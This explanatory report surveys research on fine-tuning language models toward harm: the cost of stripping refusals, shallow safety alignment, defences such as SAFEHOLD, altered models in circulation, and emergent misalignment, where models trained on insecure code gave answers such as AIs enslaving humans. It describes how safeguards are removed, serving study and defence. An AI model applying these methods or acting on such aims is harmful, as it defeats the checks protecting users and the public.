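# Fine-tuning a language model toward harmful goals and teaching it harmful knowledge: what it takes and how it is measured

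## Fine-tuning, refusals and uplift: the basic ideas

Fine-tuning is the further training of an already trained AI model on a smaller set of data or tasks. A hospital can fine-tune a general language model to draft medical notes, and speakers of a minority language can fine-tune one to write that language better. Fine-tuning can also remove behavior that the original developer trained into the model, such as refusing to help with a crime. With more work, it can perhaps also make a model pursue harm unprompted, or teach it dangerous information it did not have before. These outcomes take very different amounts of work to produce, and a test that detects one can miss the others.

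### How developers make a chatbot

A language model is a large collection of numbers, called parameters or weights, used to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) from the text before it. Training adjusts these numbers to improve the predictions. In the first stage, pretraining, the developer trains the model on a very large and varied body of text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence by a large international group of researchers, estimates that this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and that the cost for a leading system is hundreds of millions of dollars.

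Pretraining produces a base model, which mostly just continues text. Given a request for a lentil soup recipe, it may produce four more requests for soup recipes, because a forum page might continue that way. To get the model to answer, the developer next trains it on requests paired with good replies, which is called instruction tuning. Refusal training can work the same way, using harmful requests paired with polite refusals. Developers often add a round of training in which people score the model's replies and the model is trained to favour the ones they liked.

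A language model learns most of its knowledge during pretraining. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reviews the evidence for this and adds that knowledge is hard to remove once learned. Refusal training therefore leaves most of it intact, so a refusal is poor evidence that the model lacks the answer. Elicitation means getting a model to show an ability it already has, rather than teaching it a new one.

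### Ways to train a finished model further

In supervised fine-tuning, the trainer supplies requests along with the answers the model should give. Training makes each token of an answer slightly more probable, given everything before it. In reinforcement learning, the model generates the answers itself. It makes several attempts at a task, a scorer gives each one a number, and training raises the probability of the attempts that score above average. The scorer can be a person or an automatic check, such as comparing the model's result with the known answer to an arithmetic problem.

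Supervised training and reinforcement learning differ in how much information they can put into a model. *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), a set of experiments by the AI company Thinking Machines, estimates that supervised training supplies roughly one bit per token, while the usual kind of reinforcement learning supplies about one bit per attempt, however long the attempt is. One of its reinforcement learning runs used roughly 10,000 maths problems with 32 attempts at each, which comes to about 320,000 bits, or 40 kilobytes. The estimate covers methods that give a single score at the end of each attempt, and other methods might extract more. Still, it suggests that reinforcement learning is a bad way to teach a model facts. Reinforcement learning also requires a model that sometimes succeeds, because if every attempt scores zero there is nothing to reinforce.

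Either method can change all the weights, which is called full fine-tuning, or leave them fixed and train a small add-on. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) introduced the best-known add-on, the low-rank adapter. Most of a model's weights are in large matrices, or rectangular tables of numbers. LoRA freezes each chosen matrix W and adds to it the product of two thin matrices, B and A. The model then computes with W + BA, and training changes only B and A. The rank is the number of columns in B, which is also the number of rows in A.

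A matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns holds about 16.8 million numbers. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives an adapter's size as its rank times the sum of the matrix's inputs and outputs. A rank-16 adapter for this matrix therefore holds 16 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 131,072 numbers, less than one per cent of the number in the original matrix.

Adapters mainly save memory. Full fine-tuning stores several extra numbers for every weight in the model, while training an adapter stores them only for the adapter's own weights. On GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters, Hu and colleagues cut the memory needed for training from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes. The file that recorded the change shrank from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes, although using it still requires the original model.

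Thinking Machines found that the small add-on, or adapter, matched full fine-tuning on datasets of the size people normally use after pretraining, but fell behind once the data outgrew the adapter's capacity. Even when their scores match, the two methods can produce different models. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2025), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, found very different structure in the weights each method produces. A safeguard that works against adapters could conceivably fail against full fine-tuning, or the reverse, so it makes sense to test both.

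### What the computing costs

A simple rule gives the arithmetic of a training run:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The unit is the floating-point operation, which is one addition or multiplication. The rule goes back to *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), and *ScAn-Bench* (2026) explains the 6. Each parameter requires about two operations per token when the model makes its prediction. Working backwards from the error to find how each weight should change takes about four more, for a total of six.

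Suppose someone has 10 million tokens of old cookery books and wants to train a model with 8 billion parameters to write like them. The run takes 6 × 8 billion × 10 million = 4.8 × 10¹⁷ operations. Assume that a rented data-centre chip sustains 400 trillion operations a second and costs $3 an hour (both figures are round, and prices change). The job then takes 1,200 seconds, or 20 minutes, and costs $1.

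That dollar is an idealised figure. A more careful count in *Compute-Constrained Data Selection* (2024) was 12% above the rule for a model with 7 billion parameters and 20% above it for one with 70 billion. Real projects also go over the data several times, waste chip time, and discard failed runs. If all of that multiplies the cost by fifty, it is still only fifty dollars. Anyone who fine-tunes a finished model avoids the much larger cost of pretraining. *UberWeb* (2026) lists Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model of the same size, at 36 trillion tokens and 1.7 × 10²⁴ operations, which comes to about $3.6 million on the same assumptions about the chip.

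Adapters reduce computation by less than their size suggests, because every token still has to pass through the frozen weights. *Hugging Carbon* (2026), which estimates the emissions of published models, counts those weights for the same reason. Thinking Machines calculates the saving for a single matrix. Full fine-tuning performs three equally large operations on the matrix, which make the prediction, pass the error back to earlier layers, and find the change to the matrix. An adapter replaces only the last with a much smaller operation, which leaves slightly more than two thirds of the work, so the cookery run drops from a dollar to about 67 cents.

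The information in the cookery books would also fit in an adapter. At one bit per token, the books contain at most about 10 million bits. A rank-16 adapter across a whole model of this size has more than 40 million trainable parameters, and earlier work cited by Thinking Machines found that networks can store about two bits per parameter.

Reinforcement learning takes more compute than the rule implies, since the model has to generate the attempts before training on them. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) counts the compute for generating the attempts, running them through a second, reference copy of the model, and the training itself.

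These sums exclude the work of finding, writing or checking the training examples, which for some purposes may be the main expense. Casper and colleagues note that even if a model is built to resist thousands of steps of hostile fine-tuning, overcoming that resistance may take only minutes and tens of dollars' worth of computing. They consider it unclear how much of an obstacle the difficulty of getting training data is. For ordinary abilities, at least, a small amount of data can be enough. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples written by a stronger model.

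### Four things that "making a model harmful" can mean

To see the differences in a harmless case, suppose a company sells a cooking assistant it has trained never to discuss desserts.

The refusal is the easiest thing to change. The assistant already knows many dessert recipes from pretraining, so the new data only has to pair questions about desserts with direct answers, which don't need to contain anything new to the model. The result can be tested by counting how many dessert requests the model answers and then trying the recipes, because a model can comply and be wrong. The dangerous counterpart is harmful compliance, in which a model answers harmful requests but has no aim of its own.

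A model with harmful aims is like an assistant that adds sugar to every menu, including the lunch plan of a diabetic who never mentioned dessert. It is disposed to cause harm across situations, even when nobody asks for it. To instill such aims, training has to produce a tendency that carries over from one situation to the next. Questions about dessert won't reveal this tendency, since a harmless assistant would answer them too. The tester has to set ordinary tasks in which sugar has no place and check whether the assistant adds it anyway, preferably also when it has no reason to think that anyone is checking.

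Knowledge injection is training that makes a model able to recall and use facts it did not know before, so the training data must contain those facts. If a bakery has kept its best recipe secret, for example, the recipe was never in the pretraining data, and the model cannot supply it even if it does not refuse. To check whether training has taught the model the recipe, the test must ask questions that nobody could answer without it, and the model must have no access to documents or web search. The tester should also ask the model the same questions before the training, with refusals out of the way. Otherwise a right answer afterwards may come from old knowledge that the refusals were hiding, and the tester may mistake elicitation for knowledge injection.

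A model that knows every recipe may still be unable to cater a wedding, which also takes ordering, scheduling, and noticing that morning that the oven is broken. If a model gets each step right 95% of the time and can't recover from a mistake, its chance of completing twenty steps is 36%. At 99% per step, the chance is 82%, though a quiz on single questions would show little difference between the two. Training this kind of skill requires records of whole jobs done well, or a setting in which the model can attempt the job and a scorer can judge the outcome. To test the skill, evaluators give the model its tools, let it run the job to the end, and check whether it succeeded.

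Some evidence suggests that these are separate things inside a model and respond to different treatment. Casper and colleagues conclude from the studies so far that filtering a whole field of science out of the pretraining data can build a durable safeguard, while filtering for simpler propensities, such as toxicity or refusing harmful requests, does not. Presumably a few examples can bring back a habit, whereas someone has to teach a missing field of knowledge from the beginning. A person bent on harm may need more than one of the four changes, because a model with no refusals and no relevant knowledge will give fluent but useless help.

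### Downloaded weights and hosted models

What a person can do to a model depends on where its weights are. Anyone can download, run and change the weights of an open-weight model. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, compares such a model in CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* to a helper that "you just get to take home and do whatever you want with". The weights of a hosted model stay on the company's servers, and users send it requests over the internet. Some companies also let customers fine-tune a hosted model. The customer uploads examples, the company runs the training, and the customer can use the resulting model but never gets a copy of it.

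The hosting company can inspect the uploaded examples, test the modified model before anyone uses it, run separate filters over requests and answers, and close the account. Developers lose these controls once someone downloads a model's weights. They can publish filters alongside open weights, but Casper and colleagues point out that a user can trivially switch them off, and that nobody can recall the copies already in circulation. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, written jointly by the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese model developer Z.AI, acknowledge that customers can also override a hosted model's guardrails through fine-tuning services. Reliably spotting disguised harmful training data remains an unsolved problem, though the hosting company may still notice misuse and can then cut off access.

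Developers still release weights, for reasons that include independent research, lower cost, and users who cannot send private data to someone else's servers. Open weights can also help with defence. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts models, the safeguards on closed models misclassified the investigation as an attack and blocked it. CBS News reports that Hugging Face turned to open-weight models for help with the investigation.

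### Who gains, and how much

Uplift is how much more likely a person is to succeed at a harmful task with the model than with what they had before. Marginal risk is the risk a release adds beyond what existing models and other sources already make possible. Both depend on who is using the model. A textbook explanation may teach a specialist nothing and a beginner a lot, though the beginner may still be unable to act on it.

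Tse and colleagues sort the people who might misuse an open-weight model into four tiers, from ordinary users up to actors with resources comparable to a developer's own. Three tiers are enough here, so we merge the top two. The sums of money are our illustrations, based on the chip price assumed above, and are not part of their framework.

| Actor | Money | Machine-learning skill | Access to data |
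|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | Tens of dollars | None: runs models as found, including ones that others have modified | Whatever is public and easy to find |
| Skilled individual | About $4,000, which rents an eight-chip machine for a week | Can fine-tune with publicly available adapter software | Public data, and examples written by hand or with another model |
| Funded group | Millions of dollars | Full fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, software for long tasks | Private data, and specialists to write and check more |

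The table's rows are connected, because a novice doesn't have to modify a model if a more capable actor has already done so and published the result. Casper and colleagues count thousands of open-weight text models that people have fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. Tse and colleagues think this transfer from more capable actors to less capable ones matters more than any single tier.

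Larger models, however, are harder to fine-tune because they need more memory. The largest now have more than a trillion parameters, which at two bytes each take up more than two terabytes of memory before any training starts. For that reason, Tse and colleagues expect misuse of the largest open-weight models to stay concentrated among well-resourced actors.

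## Removing a model's refusals

Removing a model's refusals takes very little training, as Qi, Zeng and colleagues showed in October 2023 in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to train GPT-3.5 Turbo, then one of the company's main models, on ten harmful requests paired with compliant answers, which cost less than $0.20. They tested the model before and after training on 330 other harmful requests, 30 for each of 11 categories of use that Meta's or OpenAI's policies prohibit. GPT-4 graded the harmfulness of each answer from 1 to 5. The harmfulness rate, defined as the share of answers that got a 5, rose from 1.8% to 88.8%.

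Ten examples can't contain the answers to 330 other requests, so the fine-tuning mostly drew out knowledge the model already had. That probably explains why the rate was only slightly higher, at 91.8%, with 100 examples. Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta, needed somewhat more examples. In its 7-billion-parameter chat version, 10 examples raised the rate from 0.3% to 50%, and 50 raised it to 80%, where it stayed with 100.

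Fine-tuning on harmless data also weakened the models' refusals. Qi and colleagues trained both models on a popular public collection of everyday instructions and answers, as a company building an ordinary assistant might. GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate rose from 5.5% to 31.8%, and Llama 2's from 0.3% to 16.1%. (The starting rates vary between experiments because each gave the model different standing instructions.) The researchers suggest that a model may forget some of its refusal training as it learns something new, or that training it to be helpful may make it less likely to decline requests. Either way, a customer could weaken the safeguards without intending to or noticing.

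Companies that host fine-tuning screen the data customers upload, but the screening can miss harmful examples. As far as Qi and colleagues could tell, OpenAI's screening flagged none of theirs.

These models are now old, and OpenAI saw the results before publication, so its service may have changed. Newer evidence comes mostly from open-weight models, which users can fine-tune without going through a company.

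### Twenty-one open models

In *TAMPERBENCH*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tampered with 21 open-weight Llama, Qwen and Mistral models with between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters. Some were base models, some were instruction-tuned, and five were versions of one Llama model that other researchers had defended against tampering.

Each model faced nine attacks. Two fine-tuned the model on harmless data, to imitate an accident. Six trained it on harmful data in different ways, and one disturbed the model's internal signals while it ran, without changing its weights. An attack can fail just because its settings were badly chosen, and such a failure is weak evidence about the model. Hossain and colleagues therefore had software try 40 configurations for every pairing of attack and model, for a total of 7,560 trials.

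From each set of 40 configurations, they kept the one with the highest harm score, provided that the model lost no more than 10% of its original score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning. The harm score runs from 0 to 1 and is higher for answers that comply with the harmful request and are specific and convincing. The limit on lost ability matters because a model with a high harm score might be too damaged to help anyone. Without the limit, one attack left an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model complying with harmful requests but cut its accuracy on the general test from 59% to 18%.

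Even with the limit in place, at least one attack succeeded against each of the 21 models, and every model's worst-case score was above 0.74. For the undefended models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, the worst-case score was between 0.86 and 0.90. Some of these models already refused little before tampering. The instruction-tuned Mistral model, for example, started at 0.64.

The most effective attack, a specialised form of fine-tuning, averaged 0.84. Plain fine-tuning on harmful examples averaged 0.82 when it changed all the weights and 0.81 when it trained only an adapter. Because the specialised method adds so little, a defender can't rely on attackers' lack of expertise for protection.

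A developer's own safety training may make models in the Qwen family slightly harder to tamper with. The finished 4-billion-parameter model reached a worst-case harm score of 0.85, against 0.89 for its base version. In the Llama family, the finished models usually scored higher than their base versions. When Hossain and colleagues read the answers, the finished Llama models seemed to refuse about as often as the base models after tampering, but wrote better answers. The harm score reflects competence as well as willingness, so a more competent model can score higher even if it refuses just as often.

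The five defended models did no better overall. One defence lowered the worst-case score by 0.12, but the defended model got only about 18% of the general test right before any attack, compared with 45% for the same model without the defence. Most of that drop came from wrong answers, and some came from ignoring the required answer format. Another defence gave some protection against accidental damage from harmless data (an average of 0.26, down from 0.35) and essentially none against deliberate attacks.

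Those five may have been unlucky choices, so Hossain and colleagues also built defended models, applying seven published methods to three starting models. None withstood the full set of attacks while keeping the model's abilities. They then tried a much weaker attack, with few training steps and only 2% harmful data, and tuned two of the defences against it. In the best case, the score after the attack fell from 0.56 to 0.07. The same tuned defences left scores of 0.82 or more against the full-strength attack.

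That gap may explain why papers on defences are more hopeful than the results above. Hossain and colleagues cite the review by Casper and colleagues, which found that papers proposing a defence often report that it survives thousands or tens of thousands of steps of hostile training, while independent testers have found that the best defences survive several hundred. The people who propose a defence choose the attack they test it on, and they have no reason to search as hard as an attacker would for a way to defeat it.

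Most of the 21 models are small by current standards. In a shorter search on two larger ones, fine-tuning on 64 harmful examples brought a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model to 0.86 and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to 0.93. Both scores were higher than those of the 8-billion-parameter models in the same families under a comparable attack. Far larger models also seem vulnerable. In April 2026, evaluators of Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, reportedly cut its refusals of harmful requests from 100% to 5% with under $500 of computing and about ten hours of an expert's work. An individual could afford that much computing, although the expertise may be harder to find.

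### Why so little training is enough

The leading explanation is that refusal training mostly changes how an answer begins. For example, when a user asks for custard, the cooking assistant trained never to discuss desserts replies, "Sorry, I can't help with desserts." Training needs to do little more than make "Sorry" the likely first word, because text that begins with an apology usually goes on to decline. If the answer opens with "Warm the milk" instead, the assistant may well give the rest of the recipe, because training did little to change its predictions from that point.

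*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2025) calls this shallow safety alignment. The researchers began with models with no refusal training. The base version of Llama 2 gave harmful answers to 68.6% of a set of harmful requests. When the researchers wrote "I cannot" at the start of each answer and let the model continue, the figure fell to 16.4%, and with "I apologize, but I cannot" it fell to 2.1%. A base model with the right opening is nearly as safe as a trained one, at least by this measure. Llama 2's chat version, which has refusal training, opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" on 96.1% of the requests.

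This shows that a shortcut exists, but not that developers' training takes it. To find out, Qi and colleagues compared the base and chat versions of a model one token at a time. They took a harmful request with a harmful answer already written, fed both versions the answer up to some point, and compared the two predictions for the next token. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they separate:

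D = Σ P_chat(v) × log [P_chat(v) / P_base(v)]

The sum runs over every token v that could come next. Suppose the dessert answer has only two possible first words. The base model gives "Sorry" a 5% chance and "Warm" 95%, while the trained assistant gives "Sorry" 99% and "Warm" 1%. Then D is 0.99 × log(0.99/0.05) + 0.01 × log(0.01/0.95), or about 2.9. Ten words into the recipe, both models might give every token the same probability, such as 60% for "sugar", and D would be zero. Qi and colleagues found that the divergences in Llama 2 and Google's Gemma were much larger at the first few tokens than later on.

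A refusal that lives in the first few tokens should fail once those tokens are out of the way, and it does. Llama 2's chat version almost never gave a harmful answer when it wrote its own opening. With the first five tokens of a harmful answer already in place, it went on to produce harmful content 42.1% of the time, and with forty tokens in place, 57.0%. The probability of a whole answer is a product:

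P(answer) = P(first token) × P(the rest, given the first token)

Training can bring this product close to zero by shrinking only the first factor. The second factor can stay as large as it was in the base model, and an ordinary safety test won't reveal this because the model rarely reaches the point where the second factor matters.

Qi and colleagues also suggest why safety training mainly affects how an answer begins. People who write example refusals don't start with half a harmful answer and then refuse, so the supervised data contains no such cases. In reinforcement learning, the scorer judges answers that the model wrote itself. Once the model reliably opens with a refusal, it almost never begins a harmful answer, so it gets almost no penalty for continuing one.

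The same explanation applies to fine-tuning. When the researchers trained Llama 2's chat version on 100 harmful examples, the training signal was strongest at the first few tokens, where the model's original predictions differed most from the new answers. Its predictions also changed most there. Its rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two updates to the weights, 76.4% after four, and 87.9% after six. Six updates would be very few for learning a new subject, so the model had apparently just learned not to start with "I cannot".

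Later papers mostly accept this pattern but disagree about its cause. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) says the training signal concentrates on early tokens, which leaves later positions incompletely trained, and calls the result inevitable. That seems too strong, because the depth of a refusal depends at least partly on how the developer trains the model. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) tested a method that presents training examples in planned stages, and measured how strongly training suppressed each token of an unsafe answer. Average suppression between the 20th and the 100th token was 9.0, compared with 3.3 under a standard method, and the models also resisted harmful openings better.

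A refusal's opening words may settle less than the shallow account suggests. In *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter coding model on harmful examples and measured how likely it was to begin its answer to each harmful request with a refusal. For 32 requests, that probability was at least 90%, but in 22 of those cases the model started to refuse and then produced harmful content. Fine-tuning had evidently weakened the rest of the refusal too, so preserving the first word would not have been enough to prevent harmful answers.

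### Making refusals last

One remedy is to train the model on answers that start to comply and then switch to a refusal. In the dessert case, an example would read, "Warm the milk and whisk the Sorry, I can't help with desserts." Ordinary training data lacks such examples because nobody writes that way. Qi and colleagues further trained the chat version of Llama 2 on 256 of them, mixed with harmless requests to preserve its usefulness. When given the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the model then produced harmful content 2.8% of the time, down from 42.1% before this training. When given forty tokens, it did so 4.5% of the time. Its score on a test of general helpfulness fell by about two points, and its scores on tests of knowledge, maths and coding changed little.

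Deeper refusals help against people who can only send the model requests, but much less against people who can train it. The improved model kept its refusals slightly better under harmless fine-tuning but still lost them when fine-tuned on harmful data. Prateek Mittal, one of the paper's authors, told O'Regan (2025), in *Why it's so easy to jailbreak AI chatbots*, that deeper refusals are necessary for stronger defences but not sufficient.

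A company that hosts fine-tuning has another option, because it controls the training procedure even when the customer supplies the data. It can hold the first few tokens nearly still and let the later ones change. Qi and colleagues did this by multiplying the usual training signal at each token by a weight:

w = 2σ(β × Δ), where Δ = log P_original(token) − log P_new(token)

Here σ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the token's probability is held near its original value. Before training, the original and new models give the same probabilities, so Δ is 0 and w is 1, as in ordinary fine-tuning. Once training has made a token 20 times as likely as it was, a β of 2 reduces w to about 0.005, and further training barely raises that token's probability. With a β of 0.1, w is still about 0.85. Qi and colleagues used larger values of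 β for the first five tokens and a small one for the rest.

After fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples, Llama 2 gave harmful answers 88.9% of the time without the constraint and 4.6% of the time with it. The constraint also reduced accidental damage. Ordinary training to summarise conversations raised Llama 2's rate of harmful answers to 23.4%, while constrained training kept it at 3.2% with almost the same quality of summary. On grade-school maths, the constraint lowered Llama 2's accuracy from 41.7% to 37.4% but did not lower Gemma's.

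Simply mixing refusals into the customer's data works too, but less well. In 2023 experiments by Qi and colleagues, training GPT-3.5 Turbo on 100 harmful examples raised its harmfulness rate from 1.8% to 91.8%. When they added 100 safety examples to the harmful ones, the rate after training was 23.0%.

Tian and colleagues combine these ideas in a defence called SAFEHOLD, also for hosted fine-tuning. The company keeps eight harmful requests of its own and one standard refusal. At every update, the training minimises three things together:

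total loss = customer's loss + λ₁ × (change in the first-token predictions) + λ₂ × (error in reproducing the whole refusal)

The researchers fine-tuned five models of 3 to 8 billion parameters on 300 harmful examples and tested them on three sets of harmful coding requests. On average, the models complied 95% of the time without a defence, 47% with the best of five rival defences, and 23% with SAFEHOLD. Compliance was 72% when the researchers used only SAFEHOLD's term for the first token, and 43% when they used only its term for the whole refusal. Both terms seem to matter, which fits the researchers' finding that a model can begin to refuse and then give the harmful answer anyway.

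Complying with 23% of harmful requests is still a lot, although the original models complied with 52% of the same requests before any harmful training. SAFEHOLD didn't appear to reach its result by making the models useless or overly cautious. The defended models solved 48% of problems on a standard coding test, compared with 42% for the originals, and refused fewer than 3% of harmless requests. The undefended models complied with nearly every harmful request but, strangely, refused 59% of harmless ones. Either harmful fine-tuning disrupted their behavior in some way beyond removing refusals, or the test picked up something other than refusals.

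Compliance is also sensitive to the balance between the terms. For one of the five models, it was 35% at the chosen value of λ₂, 70% when the researchers halved λ₂, and 59% when they doubled it. A company would have to find a good balance for its own model and hope that it also worked on new data.

SAFEHOLD and the token constraint protect a model only when its developer runs the training. Someone with a copy of the weights can leave out the extra terms and fine-tune as usual. Safeguards for open-weight models therefore have to be in the weights from the start, and Hossain and colleagues broke safeguards of this kind.

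Future defences may be able to build on a model's recognition of harm, which harmful fine-tuning leaves largely in place. Tian and colleagues trained simple classifiers to tell harmful requests from harmless ones using only a model's internal signals. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the classifiers scored above 0.97 in the later layers of three models, both before and after fine-tuning. After fine-tuning, the same models complied with at least 96% of the requests on one of the tests. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that the internal signal of harm, when read at certain special tokens, grows clearer as a harmful answer gets longer. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) argues that training should tie recognition of harm to a stable recovery at any point in the answer. Past defences give little reason for confidence that such a link would survive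 someone fine-tuning the weights to break it.

### Altered models in circulation

Direct edits to a model's weights can also remove its refusals, without any training. NPR reported in May 2026 that Hugging Face listed over 6,000 models altered this way, up from about 600 in 2024 (*These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, WXXI News). They now outnumber the models on the site whose refusals were removed in other ways, according to a research consortium supported by the US Department of Homeland Security.

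The Financial Times investigated the same trade that month, in an article republished by The Irish Times as *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*. Its reporters removed the safeguards from Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes, without specialist hardware. The maker of one popular tool told them that, by his own count, people had used it to create more than 3,500 altered models and had downloaded those models 13 million times. Downloads overstate the number of users, since one person or automated system can download the same model many times. Many of the 3,500 models are presumably among NPR's 6,000.

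He also said that he had removed the safeguards from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release. If that's typical, a developer who publishes weights should assume that a version without refusals will exist the same day. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* found almost no guardrails on altered open-weight models in a 2026 pilot test.

It is much harder to establish how people use these models, because the models run on private machines where the developer can't observe them. WXXI News lists some legitimate uses, including cybersecurity research and law enforcement simulations of terrorist attacks. The evidence of misuse is anecdotal. A member of an extremist chat room claimed to have used an "uncensored" model for planning, and someone on a cybercrime forum who wanted help with scam calls got a recommendation for one of the tools. Neither case shows that a model's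 help made a difference.

### What stays the same

Removing a model's refusals leaves its knowledge about the same, and sometimes reduces it, so a low refusal rate is a weak measure of danger. If the developer kept a subject out of the pretraining data, removing refusals won't teach the model that subject. OpenAI, for instance, made a version of its open-weight model gpt-oss that doesn't refuse, but treated training for dangerous skills as additional work.

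These experiments also do not show that a model has acquired harmful aims. Their only tests of harm were harmful requests, so they could easily have missed such aims.

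## Training a model toward harmful aims

A model with harmful aims does harm even on ordinary requests, unlike a model that has only lost its refusals. Researchers found something like this by accident when a model they had trained to write insecure code also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code.

### A narrow lesson with broad effects

In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026), Betley, Warncke and colleagues report an experiment they first published in February 2025. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests. Every answer was code with a security flaw, given without comment or warning, and none of the requests mentioned security. Afterwards the model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on similar tasks.

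The researchers then asked it eight open questions, including what it would do as ruler of the world, what it would wish for, and how to make money quickly. A second model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 on alignment and above 50 on coherence, a threshold that excludes gibberish. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers. The fine-tuned version gave them about 20% of the time, and some asserted that AIs should enslave humans or praised Nazi ideology. The rate was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker models.

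Betley and colleagues call this emergent misalignment, meaning broadly harmful behavior that appears after training on a narrow set of bad examples. Models trained on secure code did not show the effect, and neither did models trained on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for example to teach a class about security. Since the code was the same, the flaws alone can't explain the result. The researchers hypothesize that the apparent intent behind the answers matters, because an assistant that supplies flawed code without mentioning the flaws looks malicious or careless, but looks helpful if the user wanted the code for a class.

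A later experiment weakened that comparison. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4.1 on the classroom version, then added cues from the training requests to the test questions, such as a statement that the task was for educational purposes. With these cues, the model gave misaligned answers at a significant rate. An innocent explanation in the training data seems to limit where misaligned behavior appears without preventing it.

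Another comparison by Betley and colleagues has held up better. They also tested models fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests, like those in the last section, and found that these models complied but didn't become broadly misaligned. The insecure-code models typically still refused explicit harmful requests but gave malicious answers to harmless questions. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, found a similar split in a model trained on risky financial advice, which showed no strong change on a standard test of harmful requests.

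### Other data and other models

Insecure code is a fairly weak way to produce the effect. In the OpenAI study *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong answers in eight fields, including health, law, car maintenance and maths. Wrong answers in each field made the model broadly misaligned, while correct answers to the same questions did not. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly larger effect than cartoonishly wrong advice, partly because models trained on the cartoonish advice gave more absurd answers, which were graded as incoherent.

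The effect doesn't depend on refusal training either. Wang and colleagues found about as much misalignment in a version of GPT-4o that had never been trained to refuse. Betley and colleagues also found it in a base model, but they had to place each question inside a programming task to get usable answers, which made it harder to tell bad intent from bad code.

Wang and colleagues summarise work by Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and others, who set out to build the simplest clean example of this effect and also saw some misalignment in small models, down to 0.5 billion parameters. A 14-billion-parameter model gave misaligned answers 40% of the time while staying coherent 99% of the time, so general damage to the model is unlikely to explain the misalignment. In some experiments they trained only a rank-1 adapter on a single matrix. For the 4,096 × 4,096 matrix used as an example earlier, that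 adapter would hold just 8,192 numbers.

Training data can make a model misaligned without looking harmful. Betley and colleagues told GPT-4o to be evil, had it continue sequences of numbers, deleted the instruction, and trained a fresh copy on the numbers. The copy gave misaligned answers, most often when the question had the same format as the training data. Many of the sequences contained numbers with bad associations, like 666, which might explain the result. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* tested this explanation with sequences from a model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code. It removed 34 such numbers, but training on the remaining data could still pass on the misalignment. A company that checks customers' training data for harmful content would find none in such a file.

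### Newer tests give a patchier picture

Most of these studies boil a model's behavior down to one number, the share of misaligned answers to a few questions. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, built a larger test, called EMERGE, with 3,202 items covering eight kinds of behavior, such as deception, discrimination and flattery. They exclude items on the subject of the fine-tuning data, since bad medical advice from a model trained on bad medical advice is no surprise. For each behavior they compute

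Δ = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

If a model deceives on 50% of items before fine-tuning and 70% after, Δ is 0.2/0.5, or 0.4. A Δ of 0 means no change, and 1 means the model misbehaves on every item after fine-tuning.

Researchers fine-tuned eight open-weight models on each of 13 datasets. The average shift across behaviors and datasets was 0.57 for Ministral-3-14B, 0.31 for Llama-3.3-70B, around 0.2 for four other models, 0.08 for Gemma-4-31B, and 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. Models trained on good answers to the same prompts barely changed. Ministral also lost almost seven points on tests of ability, so part of its large shift may be due to incompetence.

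The two newest models moved least, which could be good news. But in 48 of the Qwen model's 64 layers, the adapters left untouched the part that combines information from different tokens, so the training may have been less able to change this model. Domingues and colleagues can't tell whether this explains the result, because they ran each combination once, with one type of adapter. They also found no clear relationship between a model's size and how much it moved, whereas Betley and colleagues had found more misalignment in more capable models.

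Fine-tuning on insecure code caused less misalignment than its reputation suggests. The eight models trained on it had an average misalignment rate of 0.00 on the original eight questions, but they shifted by 0.18 on discrimination, which those questions hardly cover. Across all the fine-tuned models, the score on the eight questions tracked the overall size of the change in behavior well but often didn't show which behaviors had changed. Among pairs of models with identical scores, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behavior, usually deception.

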